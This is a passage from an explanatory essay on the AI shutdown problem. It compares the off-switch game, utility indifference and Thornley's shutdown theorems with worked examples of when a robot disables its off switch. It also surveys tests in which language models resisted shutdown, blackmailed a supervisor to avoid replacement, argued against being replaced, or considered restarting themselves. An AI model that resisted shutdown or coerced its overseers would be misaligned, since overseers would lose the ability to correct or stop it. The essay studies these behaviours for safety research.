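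In this model, the human has incomplete preferences. Suppose the household robot asks its owner to choose between keeping a box of letters and a box of photographs, and she can't compare them. If it makes her choose, she may pick the letters today and the photographs tomorrow. A robot that assumes her preferences are complete will take the reversal for a mistake, and a robot is less willing to defer to someone it considers error-prone. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot's model of her must allow for options she can't compare. They note that developers usually train language models on forced choices between two answers, which don't let people say they can't compare the two.

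For the shutdown problem, these designs make the value of shutting down depend on what the owner says, because with a fixed value the robot would ignore her. Suppose the robot's errand is worth 1 to it. If shutting down is always worth 2, the robot will shut down even if its owner tells it to carry on. If shutting down is always worth 0.5, it will carry on even if she tells it to stop.

Even if the value does depend on her instruction, a finite value may not be enough to make the robot obey. If obeying an order to stop is worth 10, a robot with an errand worth 11 ignores the order. Ordinary utilities have the *Archimedean property*, which means that enough of any small benefit outweighs any large one. Benavoli and colleagues drop this property, so their robot first compares its options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties. Nayebi can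 get the same effect with finite weights because he limits the value of the task.

Neither approach gives the robot gaps in its own preferences, so neither depends on Thornley's solution. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would struggle to learn such a rule from examples of human preferences. Absolute priority may also cause trouble when the robot is unsure whether it will be able to comply. If any increase in the chance of obeying a future order outranks any amount of useful work, the robot could keep testing its off switch and never get to the papers.

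## Why the results do not contradict each other: what a button press tells the agent

Designers have tried dropping completeness, rewarding shutdown and ranking safety above the task because ordinary agents seem prone to interfere with their shutdown buttons. The robot in the off-switch game leaves its switch alone, even though it is quite ordinary too. It has complete preferences, it maximises the expected value of a single utility function, and nobody has trained it to dislike tampering. A short calculation with the box of old papers shows that these results are consistent.

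### How wrong the value of shutdown can be

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can set the value of shutdown at 0 without losing generality, because they measure every other outcome against shutdown. For Soares and colleagues, the main difficulty is choosing the reward for shutting down, because a bad choice gives the agent a reason to tamper. Suppose shutdown is worth *c* to the household robot, and the owner's reasons for pressing the button don't depend on *c*. We can then calculate which values of *c* lead the robot to leave the button alone. This calculation doesn't come from any of the papers, but it is easy to check by hand.

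As before, there is a 75% chance that the papers are rubbish and throwing them out is worth 4, and a 25% chance that the owner needs them and throwing them out is worth −8. If the robot disables the switch and throws out the box, it gets 1 on average. If it switches itself off, it gets *c*. If it leaves the button alone, a rational owner presses only when she needs the papers, so it gets

0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × *c* = 3 + 0.25*c*.

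This is at least 1 when *c* is at least −8, and at least *c* when *c* is at most 4. The robot therefore leaves the button alone for every *c* from −8 to 4, though at either end another option is equally good.

If a switch that fires at random a quarter of the time replaces the owner, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25*c*. This is at least 1 only if *c* is 1 or more, and at least *c* only if *c* is 1 or less, so the robot leaves the switch alone only if *c* is 1.

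An owner who makes the wrong choice at a rate *e* falls between these cases. She presses the button with probability 0.25 + 0.5*e*, and leaving it alone is worth

3 − 5*e* + (0.25 + 0.5*e*)*c*.

Comparing this with 1 and with *c* gives a range from (5*e* − 2)/(0.25 + 0.5*e*) to (3 − 5*e*)/(0.75 − 0.5*e*).

| Who or what controls the switch | Lowest *c* at which the robot leaves it alone | Highest *c* |
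|---|---|---|
| Rational owner | −8 | 4 |
| Owner who is wrong 10% of the time | −5 | 3.57 |
| Owner who is wrong 20% of the time | −2.86 | 3.08 |
| Owner who is wrong 30% of the time | −1.25 | 2.5 |
| Owner who is wrong 40% of the time | 0 | 1.82 |
| Owner who is wrong 45% of the time | 0.53 | 1.43 |
| Owner who is wrong 50% of the time | 1 | 1 |
| Random switch | 1 | 1 |

In the 40% row, the lowest acceptable *c* is 0. This agrees with the original game, where shutdown is worth 0 and the robot stops asking when the error rate reaches 40%. Above 50%, no value of *c* works, because the owner is more likely to press the button when the papers are rubbish than when she needs them.

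Both ends of the range have a simple meaning. The lower end is the average value of throwing out the box in the cases where the owner presses the button, and the upper end is its average value in the cases where she doesn't. This holds for any belief about *U* and any pattern of mistakes. Leaving the button alone beats disabling it by

Pr(press) × (*c* − E[*U* | press]),

and it beats switching off by

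Pr(no press) × (E[*U* | no press] − *c*).

The distance between the two averages therefore measures how much the owner tells the robot by pressing or not pressing. Designers can be far off in their choice of *c* if she tells it a lot, but they have to get *c* exactly right if she tells it nothing, because both averages then equal the overall average of 1.

If shutdown were also worth *c* to the owner, and she took that into account, she would never press the button when *c* was below −8 and would always press it when *c* was above 4. The robot would then gain nothing by tampering, so it would be indifferent outside the range, as Theorem 1 of the off-switch game implies. The range matters when the robot's value for shutdown differs from hers. If shutdown is worth 0 to her, designers can give the robot a value that is 7 too low, or 3 too high, and it will still leave the button alone.

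### The same threshold in the 2015 theorem

The lower end of the range also follows from Theorem 1 of Soares and colleagues. Their theorem compares leaving the button alone with a manipulative action that makes a press less likely but gives the agent less if nobody presses. The agent prefers to manipulate whenever the reward for shutting down is below

ζ = *v* − *pχ*/*δ*.

Here *v* is the value of the manipulative action if nobody presses the button, and *p* is the chance that nobody presses it if the agent doesn't manipulate. Manipulating reduces what the agent gets when nobody presses the button by *χ* and raises the chance that nobody presses it by *δ*.

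For the box of papers, manipulating means disabling the switch, so *v* is 1. A rational owner leaves the button unpressed 75% of the time, and only when the papers are rubbish, so *p* is 0.75 and the unpressed case is worth 4. Disabling the switch lowers that to 1, so *χ* is 3, and it raises the chance of no press from 75% to 100%, so *δ* is 0.25. The threshold is

ζ = 1 − 0.75 × 3/0.25 = −8.

With an owner who is wrong 10% of the time, the same formula gives −5, as in the table. A symmetric argument, like the one behind their Theorem 2, gives the upper end. A robot that ensures it is switched off gets *c* instead of 3 + 0.25*c*, which is an improvement only when *c* is above 4.

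The off-switch game therefore fits inside the 2015 framework, and both theorems are true of the deferring robot. It would disable its switch if shutdown were worth −9 to it, and switch itself off if shutdown were worth 5. Soares and colleagues mention in a footnote that an approximate reward may be good enough if the agent would lose a lot through manipulation, and that the reward has to be more exact as that loss shrinks. In the earlier example with the hidden remote control, the loss was wasted time. In the off-switch game, disabling the switch takes no time or effort, and the robot loses 3 only because it gives up its owner's judgement. With a random switch there is no judgement to give up, so the loss falls to 0 and the threshold rises to 1.

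### The owner and the mechanical arm

A rational owner resembles the arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails, because in both cases an unpressed button is good news for the agent. Soares and colleagues consider it a failure that the agent wants to build the arm, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider the owner's press a good reason for the agent to defer.

The two cases differ in what a press achieves. When the owner presses the button, the robot stops and the papers are still in the hall, but when the arm presses it, the coin has already landed tails and the press improves nothing. A robot that gives shutdown its real value can tell these cases apart. If shutdown is worth 0, building the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching the coin. Waiting for the owner is worth 3, compared with 1 for acting without her.

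Utility indifference hides the difference by raising the value of the pressed case to match the unpressed one. The arm then seems worth 10 and waiting for the owner seems worth 4. A utility-indifferent robot would leave this owner's button alone, but for a poor reason. It expects to receive 4 even when she stops it, as if every box contained rubbish.

### Why the First Theorem doesn't apply

Thornley's First Theorem seems to pose a greater threat, because it covers any agent that meets six conditions, and the deferring robot can meet all of them. The robot maximises expected utility and thinks a step ahead. It doesn't mind tampering as such, because throwing out rubbish is worth 4 to it whether or not it has disabled the switch first. It also prefers an unpressed button to a pressed one, because when the button is unpressed it gets to throw out papers nobody needs. The theorem therefore seems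 to imply that the robot will try to prevent a press.

The robot escapes because of how Thornley defines the situation. In a shutdown-influencing state, the agent's choice affects only the chance that someone presses the button. Once the button is pressed or left unpressed, each possible future has to be equally likely whichever action the agent took. The off-switch game breaks this rule. With shutdown worth 0, the robot's choices look like this:

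| Robot's action | Chance of a press | Average value if nobody presses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 25% | 4 | 3 |
| Disable the switch (Prevent) | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Switch itself off (Cause) | 100% | (doesn't arise) | 0 |

If the robot leaves the button alone and nobody presses it, the papers are certainly rubbish. If the robot disables the button, nobody can press it, but there is still a 25% chance that the owner needs the papers. An unpressed button is therefore worth 4 if the robot leaves it alone and 1 if the robot tampers with it, so tampering makes an unpressed button more likely but less valuable. Thornley's proof begins by showing that, if the button goes unpressed, the agent is indifferent between what it expects after tampering and what it expects after leaving the button alone. The deferring robot is not indifferent, so that step fails for it.

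With a random switch, the definition does fit, because an unpressed button is worth 1 whatever the robot did. The First Theorem then implies that the robot disables the switch if *c* is below 1 and switches itself off if *c* is above 1, as shown in the last row of the table of ranges.

Thornley himself relaxes this rule for the Third Theorem because tampering usually uses up resources. In the off-switch game, tampering instead breaks the rule because it removes a connection between the button and what the owner needs.

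The theorem still doesn't apply if we describe trajectories in less detail. Suppose a trajectory records what the robot did and what happened to the box, but not whether the owner needed the papers. An unpressed button then leads to the same future either way, in which the box is gone, so Thornley's definition fits. But the robot now fails one of the six conditions, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. It prefers the trajectory in which it left the button alone and threw out the box (worth 4 on average) to the one in which it disabled the switch and threw out the box (worth 1 on average), because only in the former did its owner have the chance to object.

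Thornley claims that to be sure an agent won't manipulate its button, we must be sure it violates at least one of his conditions. But when trajectories are specified in detail, the deferring robot satisfies all of them and still leaves the button alone. His claim therefore needs the qualification that the agent must sometimes face a situation of the kind he defines.

The Second and Third Theorems still apply to the deferring robot. It has many preferences about the button, and it would give up something to avoid a shutdown it knew was a mistake. For example, if it were certain that the papers were rubbish, it would give up almost 4 to stop its owner from pressing the button by accident. But in the off-switch game, the robot can't tell in advance which presses would be accidents, and a rational owner never presses the button by accident. The robot can therefore prefer an unpressed button without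 acting on that preference.

### How strong is this reason?

The deferring robot leaves the button alone because tampering would deprive it of its owner's judgement, not because it was trained to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that developers could train a dislike general enough to cover every trick, from decoy buttons to misleading arguments. The deferring robot doesn't need a list of tricks to avoid, because it would lose its owner's judgement by talking her out of pressing the button just as surely as by cutting the wire. This holds at least while the robot has no other way to find out what she needs.

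His other doubt, about strength, is harder to answer. Suppose throwing out the box is worth 10,000 instead of 4 in the good case, with everything else unchanged. The robot still defers to a rational owner, since waiting is worth 7,500 and acting at once is worth 7,498. But if she is wrong 10% of the time, waiting is worth about 6,750, and the robot throws out the box without asking. It would wait only for an owner who is wrong less than about once in 3,750 decisions. A big enough opportunity can therefore outweigh this reason to wait, just as Thornley fears it could outweigh a trained aversion.

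The robot's confidence also matters. If its owner is wrong 10% of the time, a robot that is 99% sure the papers are rubbish leaves the button alone only if *c* is between 3 and about 3.99. If the robot is certain, *c* has to be exactly 4, no matter how good her judgement is. The range depends on how much the robot thinks it can still learn from its owner, even though she may be telling it a great deal. This is why the result fails under misspecification and fully updated deference.

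### A press that tells the robot nothing it cares about

A button press can be informative without changing the value the robot assigns to an action. Suppose the household robot values only a clear hall, and throwing out a box is worth 1 to it whether or not anyone needs the contents. Its owner is rational and presses the button only when she needs the papers in the box. The robot can infer from a press that she needs them, but it learns nothing about how good throwing out the box would be by its own standard. The action is worth 1 whether or not she presses the button, so the range shrinks to *c* = 1, as it would with a random switch.

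Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore build two properties into their robot. It has to understand that it is maximising value for its owner, or it will treat her considered decision as a chance event that carries no information about what she values. It also must not assume that it can measure that value perfectly, because it would then treat any disagreement as her mistake.

This explains much of the apparent conflict with the shutdown theorems. Thornley's fact-finding agent cares about the number of facts it discovers. If people press its button because they have run out of money or changed their minds about the project, it learns nothing from a press about how many facts it would have found. His stipulation is then approximately true, and so is his conclusion. But if people pressed the button mainly when the agent was about to record errors that counted against it, the agent would have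 a reason to let them.

### Thorstad's request to stop

Thorstad makes a similar point with a different argument, which starts with an example about his dog. On a walk, the dog picks up something disgusting and drops it when he tells it to. Other things being equal, the dog prefers eating the thing to leaving it, but given that Thorstad has told it to drop the thing, it prefers to drop it. This second preference is conditional, and Thorstad argues that the First Theorem covers only unconditional preferences. The theorem's agent considers whether it would do better on or off, but nobody in the model has asked it to shut down.

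He therefore adds a step in which a human may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. He calls the result an Enriched Shutdown-Influencing State. A request changes two things.

The agent now thinks a press is more likely, but it also has evidence that carrying on may end very badly, especially if people can say how worried they are. Because a catastrophe would be so bad, even a small increase in its probability may lead the agent to prefer shutdown. The box of papers example works the same way on a smaller scale. If an owner who is wrong 10% of the time says "stop", the robot's estimate of the value of throwing out the box falls from 1 to −5, so it now prefers the button to be pressed, which is worth 0.

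This is consistent with the First Theorem, under which a robot that prefers a pressed button will try to get it pressed, as this robot now does. Thorstad sees no harm in this because he doesn't require agents to avoid encouraging their own shutdown. The robot is still indifferent to tampering in itself, so it can meet all of Thornley's conditions, but they no longer lead it to resist shutdown.

The agent's history also changes, because it now begins with a request. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes may see nothing wrong with hiding the remote control when nobody has said anything, but mind doing so after its owner has asked it to stop. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation without any special training about buttons.

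*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* gives a more formal version of this idea, in which the value of shutting down depends on what the human has said. In the box of papers example, a request can lower Thorstad's agent's estimate of the action's value, while an instruction in this model changes *c*.

In Thorstad's argument and the off-switch game, the agents choose at different times. Thorstad's agent chooses after it has heard the request to stop, so his argument explains why it would listen. It doesn't explain why an agent would let people make the request, and an agent that began to worry only when told to stop might already have prevented people from telling it. In the off-switch game, the robot chooses before its owner has said anything, and it lets her speak because it expects to learn from her.

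### Does the agent care, and does it understand?

An obvious objection to Thorstad is that he assumes an agent that cares about human preferences and reads the request correctly. Without those traits, an agent can become more likely to resist shutdown when asked to shut down. Take the robot that values only a clear hall, and suppose that a clear hall is worth 1 to it, shutdown is worth 0, and disabling its button reduces the value of the outcome by 0.3. If it thinks there is a 20% chance of a press, leaving the button alone is worth 0.8 and disabling it is worth 0.7, so it leaves the button alone. Then its owner asks it to shut down. The robot treats her request only as evidence that a press is coming, and raises its estimate to 90%. Leaving the button alone is now worth only 0.1, so the robot disables it.

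A robot that does care can still misunderstand. It might think "stop" applies only to one box and carry on with the next, or decide that its owner has made one of her usual mistakes, as the robot with the sign error does in Carey's game.

Thorstad anticipates this reply. He grants that his opponents can assume that agents will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state them emphatically. But he thinks they would then have to spell out and defend that assumption, which goes far beyond anything in the First Theorem. Thornley argues that it is hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad compares agents that fall short of this to his dog, which often disobeys him but will not eat him. He says it doesn't follow from Thornley's argument that these agents would care so little about what people want that they would go on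 to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

The two philosophers are partly answering different questions. Thorstad asks whether the theorem by itself supports the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and he is right that it doesn't. The theorem takes an agent's preferences as given, so it can't show that those preferences will disregard people. Thornley asks how developers could be confident that a button would work. He wants one because developers may fail to give an agent the right goals, and a button that works only if they have partly succeeded is a weaker safeguard than he is looking for. Such a button still has some value, because an agent could misunderstand many of its owner's wishes and still understand "stop, this is dangerous", which is much easier to learn than everything she wants.

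### The models side by side

Carey and Everitt built a framework general enough to compare these models. In it, an AI makes a decision, a human either asks it to shut down or doesn't, the AI makes another decision, and then it either shuts down or carries on, with some effect on the human's utility. They note that the human in their framework can follow any policy, whereas in the off-switch game she is rational or noisily rational. They also represent her utility explicitly, unlike Soares and colleagues. They separate the AI's decision to obey from whether everything shuts down, so an AI that obeys but leaves a helper running still counts as on.

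| | Off-switch game | Soares and colleagues | Thornley | Thorstad's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose utility the agent maximises | The human's, which it knows only partly | A combination of the programmers' untrusted draft and a function that rewards shutdown | None need exist; it follows its own preferences, whatever they are | None need exist; its preferences include some concern for people's wishes |
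| What a press or request means to it | The action is probably bad for her | The shutdown function now applies | The trajectory ends | Carrying on may be disastrous, and someone wants it to stop |
| What the model tests | Whether it bypasses the human or switches itself off | All five desiderata | Whether it tries to prevent or cause a press | Whether it resists a request when its actions would lead to catastrophe |
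| Which agents the claim covers | One kind of agent, facing a human who chooses well enough | Any agent with a badly chosen fixed reward; then one particular correction | Every agent that meets the conditions | Many agents that care about people's wishes, without a theorem |

The last row matters most for whether the results conflict. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that one kind of agent defers under certain conditions, while Thornley shows that every agent of a certain kind interferes in a certain kind of situation. These claims could contradict each other only if both applied to the same agent in the same situation. They don't both apply to the deferring robot, because its owner's decision gives it information that Thornley's definition excludes.

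The models also differ in how they define success. In the off-switch game, the robot's score is the human's utility, and leaving the switch alone is good only because it raises that score. Thornley's problem instead defines success by how the agent treats the button. Carey and Everitt show that an agent can serve a user's wishes without obeying her. Under one policy, their chatbot manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what she asks. It still meets their definition of "shutdown alignment", because it works out from her answers what she really wants and shuts down when it should, but she has no control over it. The off-switch game can't produce this policy, because its robot can learn what its owner wants only by leaving her in control of the switch.

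## What shutdown tests on language models show about these assumptions

Researchers specify the preferences and priors of the agents in the formal models. Developers train large language models on text and then on examples and ratings of good answers, without specifying preferences or priors, and nobody can extract a utility function from the trained model. To find out whether a language model resembles any of the agents in the formal models, researchers have to threaten it with shutdown and record what it does.

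Some early tests asked language models about their goals and about being shut down. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and that models with more training on human ratings expressed more desire to avoid shutdown. A model's answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of how it would act, so later tests gave models tools and a job to finish.

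### Maths problems with a shutdown in the middle

Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues ran what Thorstad calls the most comprehensive of these tests. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

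Thorstad doesn't find this surprising. The researchers had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it, so the models behaved as the single-minded coffee robot would.

When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time when the prompt added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt said that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

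Resistance to shutdown also depended on where the instruction to allow it appeared. Developers usually put their most authoritative instructions in a system prompt, which comes before anything the user writes. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, most models in Schlatter's study resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt than in the user's message. None of the formal models predicts this, since none of them takes into account where an instruction is placed.

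Thorstad reports that in a 2025 follow-up, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, removed the resistance entirely in three leading models by also explaining how to comply, which was to keep asking for the next problem. The instruction "allow yourself to be shut down" suggests doing nothing, but in this test the model had to trigger the shutdown itself. The models also complied when the researchers told them that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad treats this as giving the models a reason for the request. It also makes the test harder, because a model that valued its own survival would have more reason to resist.

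Palisade Research, the group behind the original study, found that models resisted shutdown more often when told that they would never run again, according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*. This result is compatible with the follow-up, though it seems to point the other way. A weak preference for staying on may have no visible effect when an instruction puts shutdown above everything else, but it could still lead a model to resist when the instructions are ambiguous. The follow-up is therefore good evidence against a strong survival drive, but it provides little evidence either way about a weak one.

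Palisade also disputes that better wording solves the problem. According to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, the group found that strict prompts reduce resistance but often don't end it, and it expects models in real use to receive conflicting instructions often. In a February 2026 report, Palisade described a robot controlled by a language model that resisted shutdown in the physical world. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced this resistance but didn't eliminate it. The psychologist Peter J. Marshall, in an article summarised by Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, observes that it is still an open question why some resistance persists even when instructions have a clear order of priority.

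Thorstad adds that the maths test involved no significant harm, that it is one study of one task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4. He thinks one could read the results for the other twelve models as evidence against widespread resistance.

### Blackmail, and how training reduced it

In a test published in 2025, Lynch and colleagues gave Claude 4, a model family from the AI company Anthropic, access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut the system down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

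This behaviour is harder to attribute to unclear instructions. The forum post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* notes that the threat of replacement alone sometimes produced blackmail, and that the blackmail continued when the researchers added explicit safety instructions.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this behavior mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave. In a related test of research sabotage, the model misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

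Their attempts to fix the problem are relevant to Thornley's doubt that a trained aversion would be general enough. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the test. The average rate of misconduct over three tests, including blackmail, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate dropped to about 3%. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice.

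According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. But a perfect score can mislead if the training resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero after training on similar scenarios, yet misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Thornley's worry was justified for training on near-copies of the test, although the advice conversations suggest that some training generalises.

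Training can also produce self-preservation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that learned to value their continued operation from single question-and-answer exchanges. In longer conversations, they argued against being replaced, citing unfinished work and the loss of what they had learned about their users.

### Models released in 2026

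*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) tested seven newer models. Each test takes a recording of an AI agent working on a software task, cuts it off partway through, inserts a request to stop, and records what the model under test does next. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that proves the request came from its operator. Postponing and carrying on with the task both count as non-compliance.

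The tasks came from two benchmarks, one for fixing bugs and one for work at the command line, and from recorded sessions with real developers. Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 trials with the signature check, plus a smaller set on the two benchmarks without it. The table gives the percentage of responses that didn't comply:

| Model | Bug fixing, with check | Bug fixing, no check | Command line, with check | Command line, no check | Developer sessions, with check |
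|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0 | 23.0 | 0 |

The pattern of 2025 holds only in part. Some models still keep working after a request to stop, but successors of GPT-5 and Grok 4 almost never do when they can check who is asking. The two tests differ, however, because Schlatter and colleagues warned models of a shutdown that they could still avert, while Biyani and colleagues record the response to a request that has already arrived. As Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, a model that had talked its operator out of making the request would get a perfect score on their test. Such foresight is plausible. IT之家's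 *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal model considered arranging its own restart after reading that it faced shutdown, then dropped the idea.

The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Two other models judged how likely the transcripts were to be evaluations, and gave the benchmark transcripts average scores of 0.95 and 0.98. The developer sessions scored 0.79, about the same as transcripts of real use, so the low rates in that column are probably more trustworthy. The judges' scores don't show whether the tested models recognised the tests.

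The signature check raises compliance in most comparisons, roughly as one would expect from the off-switch game, since a request that anyone could have sent resembles a random switch. Biyani and colleagues also hid requests to stop in files that the models read while working, which the models should have ignored. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Grok 4.6 in 15, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. Low resistance can therefore mean that a model will stop for anybody. But the signature check came with other changes, including explicit instructions about how to stop, so it may have worked for the same reason that clearer wording worked in the maths test.

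### A means to a goal, confusion or habit

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by TRT World, gives the same explanation as Omohundro, that survival is a means to other goals. Several results fit this explanation if the goal is the task at hand. In the newer test, models with a signature check complied most readily when the request said that the task had been cancelled, so staying on would no longer help to finish it. In the developer sessions, non-compliance was 0.3% for cancelled tasks and 2.7% for a bare "stop now". However, it was only 0.4% when the request cited a human overseer and gave no reason, so the value of the task can't be the whole explanation.

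In other cases, models failed to comply because they were confused. Kimi K3, told that it had nearly exhausted its budget and must stop, responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget", mistaking an order to stop for a deadline. In the command-line tasks, models called the request suspicious in 39% of non-compliant responses. Most of these responses came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check that could have shown whether the request was genuine.

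Much of the remaining behaviour looks like habit. In the bug-fixing tasks, about half of the non-compliant responses contained no justification, and most simply issued the next command. A system trained repeatedly to finish tasks might well do this without weighing anything up. The effect of moving an instruction from one prompt to another also seems easier to explain as a learned response to text than as a calculation about goals.

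These explanations overlap, since training a model to finish tasks could produce both the habit and something that works like a goal. In new situations, a model pursuing a goal should try harder when more work is at stake and find unfamiliar ways to avoid shutdown, while a habit should weaken as the situation becomes less like training. The reasons the models give for their behavior can't be used to distinguish the two. In the newer test, another AI system sorted those reasons into categories, and Biyani and colleagues warn that the stated reasons don't establish the underlying motive.

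### What the formal models would predict

| Model | Prediction for a shutdown test | Why the results don't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | The agent stops more readily if it is unsure of its task's value and trusts the person's judgement | Nobody varied these two things separately |
| Utility indifference | The agent stops on request but may leave helpers running | The tests contained no helpers |
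| Shutdown theorems | An agent that prefers to carry on acts *before* the press | The maths test fits, but a habit would produce the same result |
| Preferences only between trajectories of the same length | The agent gives up nothing to stay on, however much work remains | The tests measured no such sacrifice |

The newer test has little bearing on Thornley's First Theorem, which concerns what an agent does before anyone presses its shutdown button. The maths test is more relevant, but the theorem assumes the agent prefers the button to stay unpressed. If we infer that preference from the model's resistance, we can't use the theorem to explain the resistance.

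Completeness is hard to test because a single rate of resistance fits several kinds of preference. Suppose a model stays on in half of its runs when three problems remain. It could be indifferent between staying on and shutting down, have a preferential gap between them, or have a preference that it follows unreliably. To tell these apart, researchers would have to add a fourth problem and run the test again. An indifferent agent should now always stay on, an agent with a gap might still stay on half the time, and an unreliable one should stay on somewhat more often. Thornley's team has tested small models it had trained to have gaps on choices like this, but Schlatter and colleagues varied the instructions instead.

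Changing the instructions can't isolate the prior either. If the household robot's owner tells it that the shutdown button takes priority over the errand, it may value shutdown more, or it may conclude that the errand matters less to her than it had thought. It stops in both cases, but only the second is the kind of deference found in the off-switch game. A robot with a fixed rule that shutdown comes first would also stop, without learning anything about her wishes.

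One of Kimi's responses fits more than one formal model. Kimi checked the signature on a scheduled shutdown, confirmed that the request was genuine, and then asked to postpone because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Under Thornley's theorems, one would look for a preference for finishing the task. In the off-switch game, the same response could come from a robot that thinks the request is a mistake. Kimi also resembles the robot that Garber and colleagues describe, which knows something its owner doesn't, in this case that the work is done.

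Researchers could tell a deferring robot from one with a fixed rule by keeping the instructions the same and varying how often the operator's past requests to stop had turned out to be justified. The deferring robot should comply less as that record gets worse, while the robot with a fixed rule shouldn't change. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control for self-preservation. It asks a model to choose between a deployed system and its possible replacement, once in each role. The performance figures are the same both times, so they can't explain a choice that changes with the role.

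## How machine learning researchers and philosophers received each result

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote for AI researchers in general, Soares and colleagues mostly for people already worried about very capable AI, and Thornley for academic philosophers. Readers judged the formal results by the standards of their own fields, and some credited Soares and colleagues with a claim that isn't in their 2015 paper.

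### Where the results appeared

Soares presented *Corrigibility* in 2015 at a workshop on AI and ethics, held alongside the annual conference of AAAI, a scientific society for AI. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the off-switch game at an AAAI workshop in San Francisco in February 2017. Toby Walsh edited the proceedings of both workshops. The off-switch game reached a larger audience later in 2017, in the main track of the general AI conference IJCAI.

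| Year | Work | Venue |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Soares and colleagues | AAAI workshop on AI and ethics |
| 2016 | Orseau and Armstrong | UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI |
| 2017 | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | AAAI workshop, then the main track of IJCAI |
| 2018 | Carey | AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society |
| 2023 | Carey and Everitt | UAI |
| 2024 | Thornley's theorems | *Philosophical Studies* |
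| 2025 | Thornley and colleagues' first training experiments | *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* |
| 2025 | Neth; Goldstein and Robinson | *Philosophical Studies* |

*Corrigibility* had four authors, three of whom worked at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Carey acknowledges MIRI's support for his critique of the off-switch game. *The Off-Switch Game* was written by researchers who were all at Berkeley, though Abbeel was also at OpenAI. Thornley's paper grew out of a contest entry. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave the contest $75,000 over a year and a half as part of its work on risks from advanced AI.

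Much of this research therefore depended on organisations that already took those risks seriously. This probably influenced which questions people worked on, but it doesn't affect the correctness of the proofs, which anyone can check.

### A failed design that some readers took for an impossibility proof

MIRI announced *Corrigibility* in a post, *New paper*, that presented corrigibility as a new problem area. MIRI said that no proposal had yet been shown to meet all of the authors' desiderata, which left the problem "wide-open".

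Some readers remembered MIRI's 2015 paper as making a stronger claim than it did. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* invited essays on the shutdown problem for a contest that Thornley later entered. A long argument followed in the comments, where one person asked Koen Holtman, who had written several papers on corrigibility, why "MIRI's supposed impossibility results" were false. Holtman replied that MIRI had no such results, since the 2015 paper showed only that one approach had failed. He thinks the paper "somehow launched the myth that corrigibility is super-hard".

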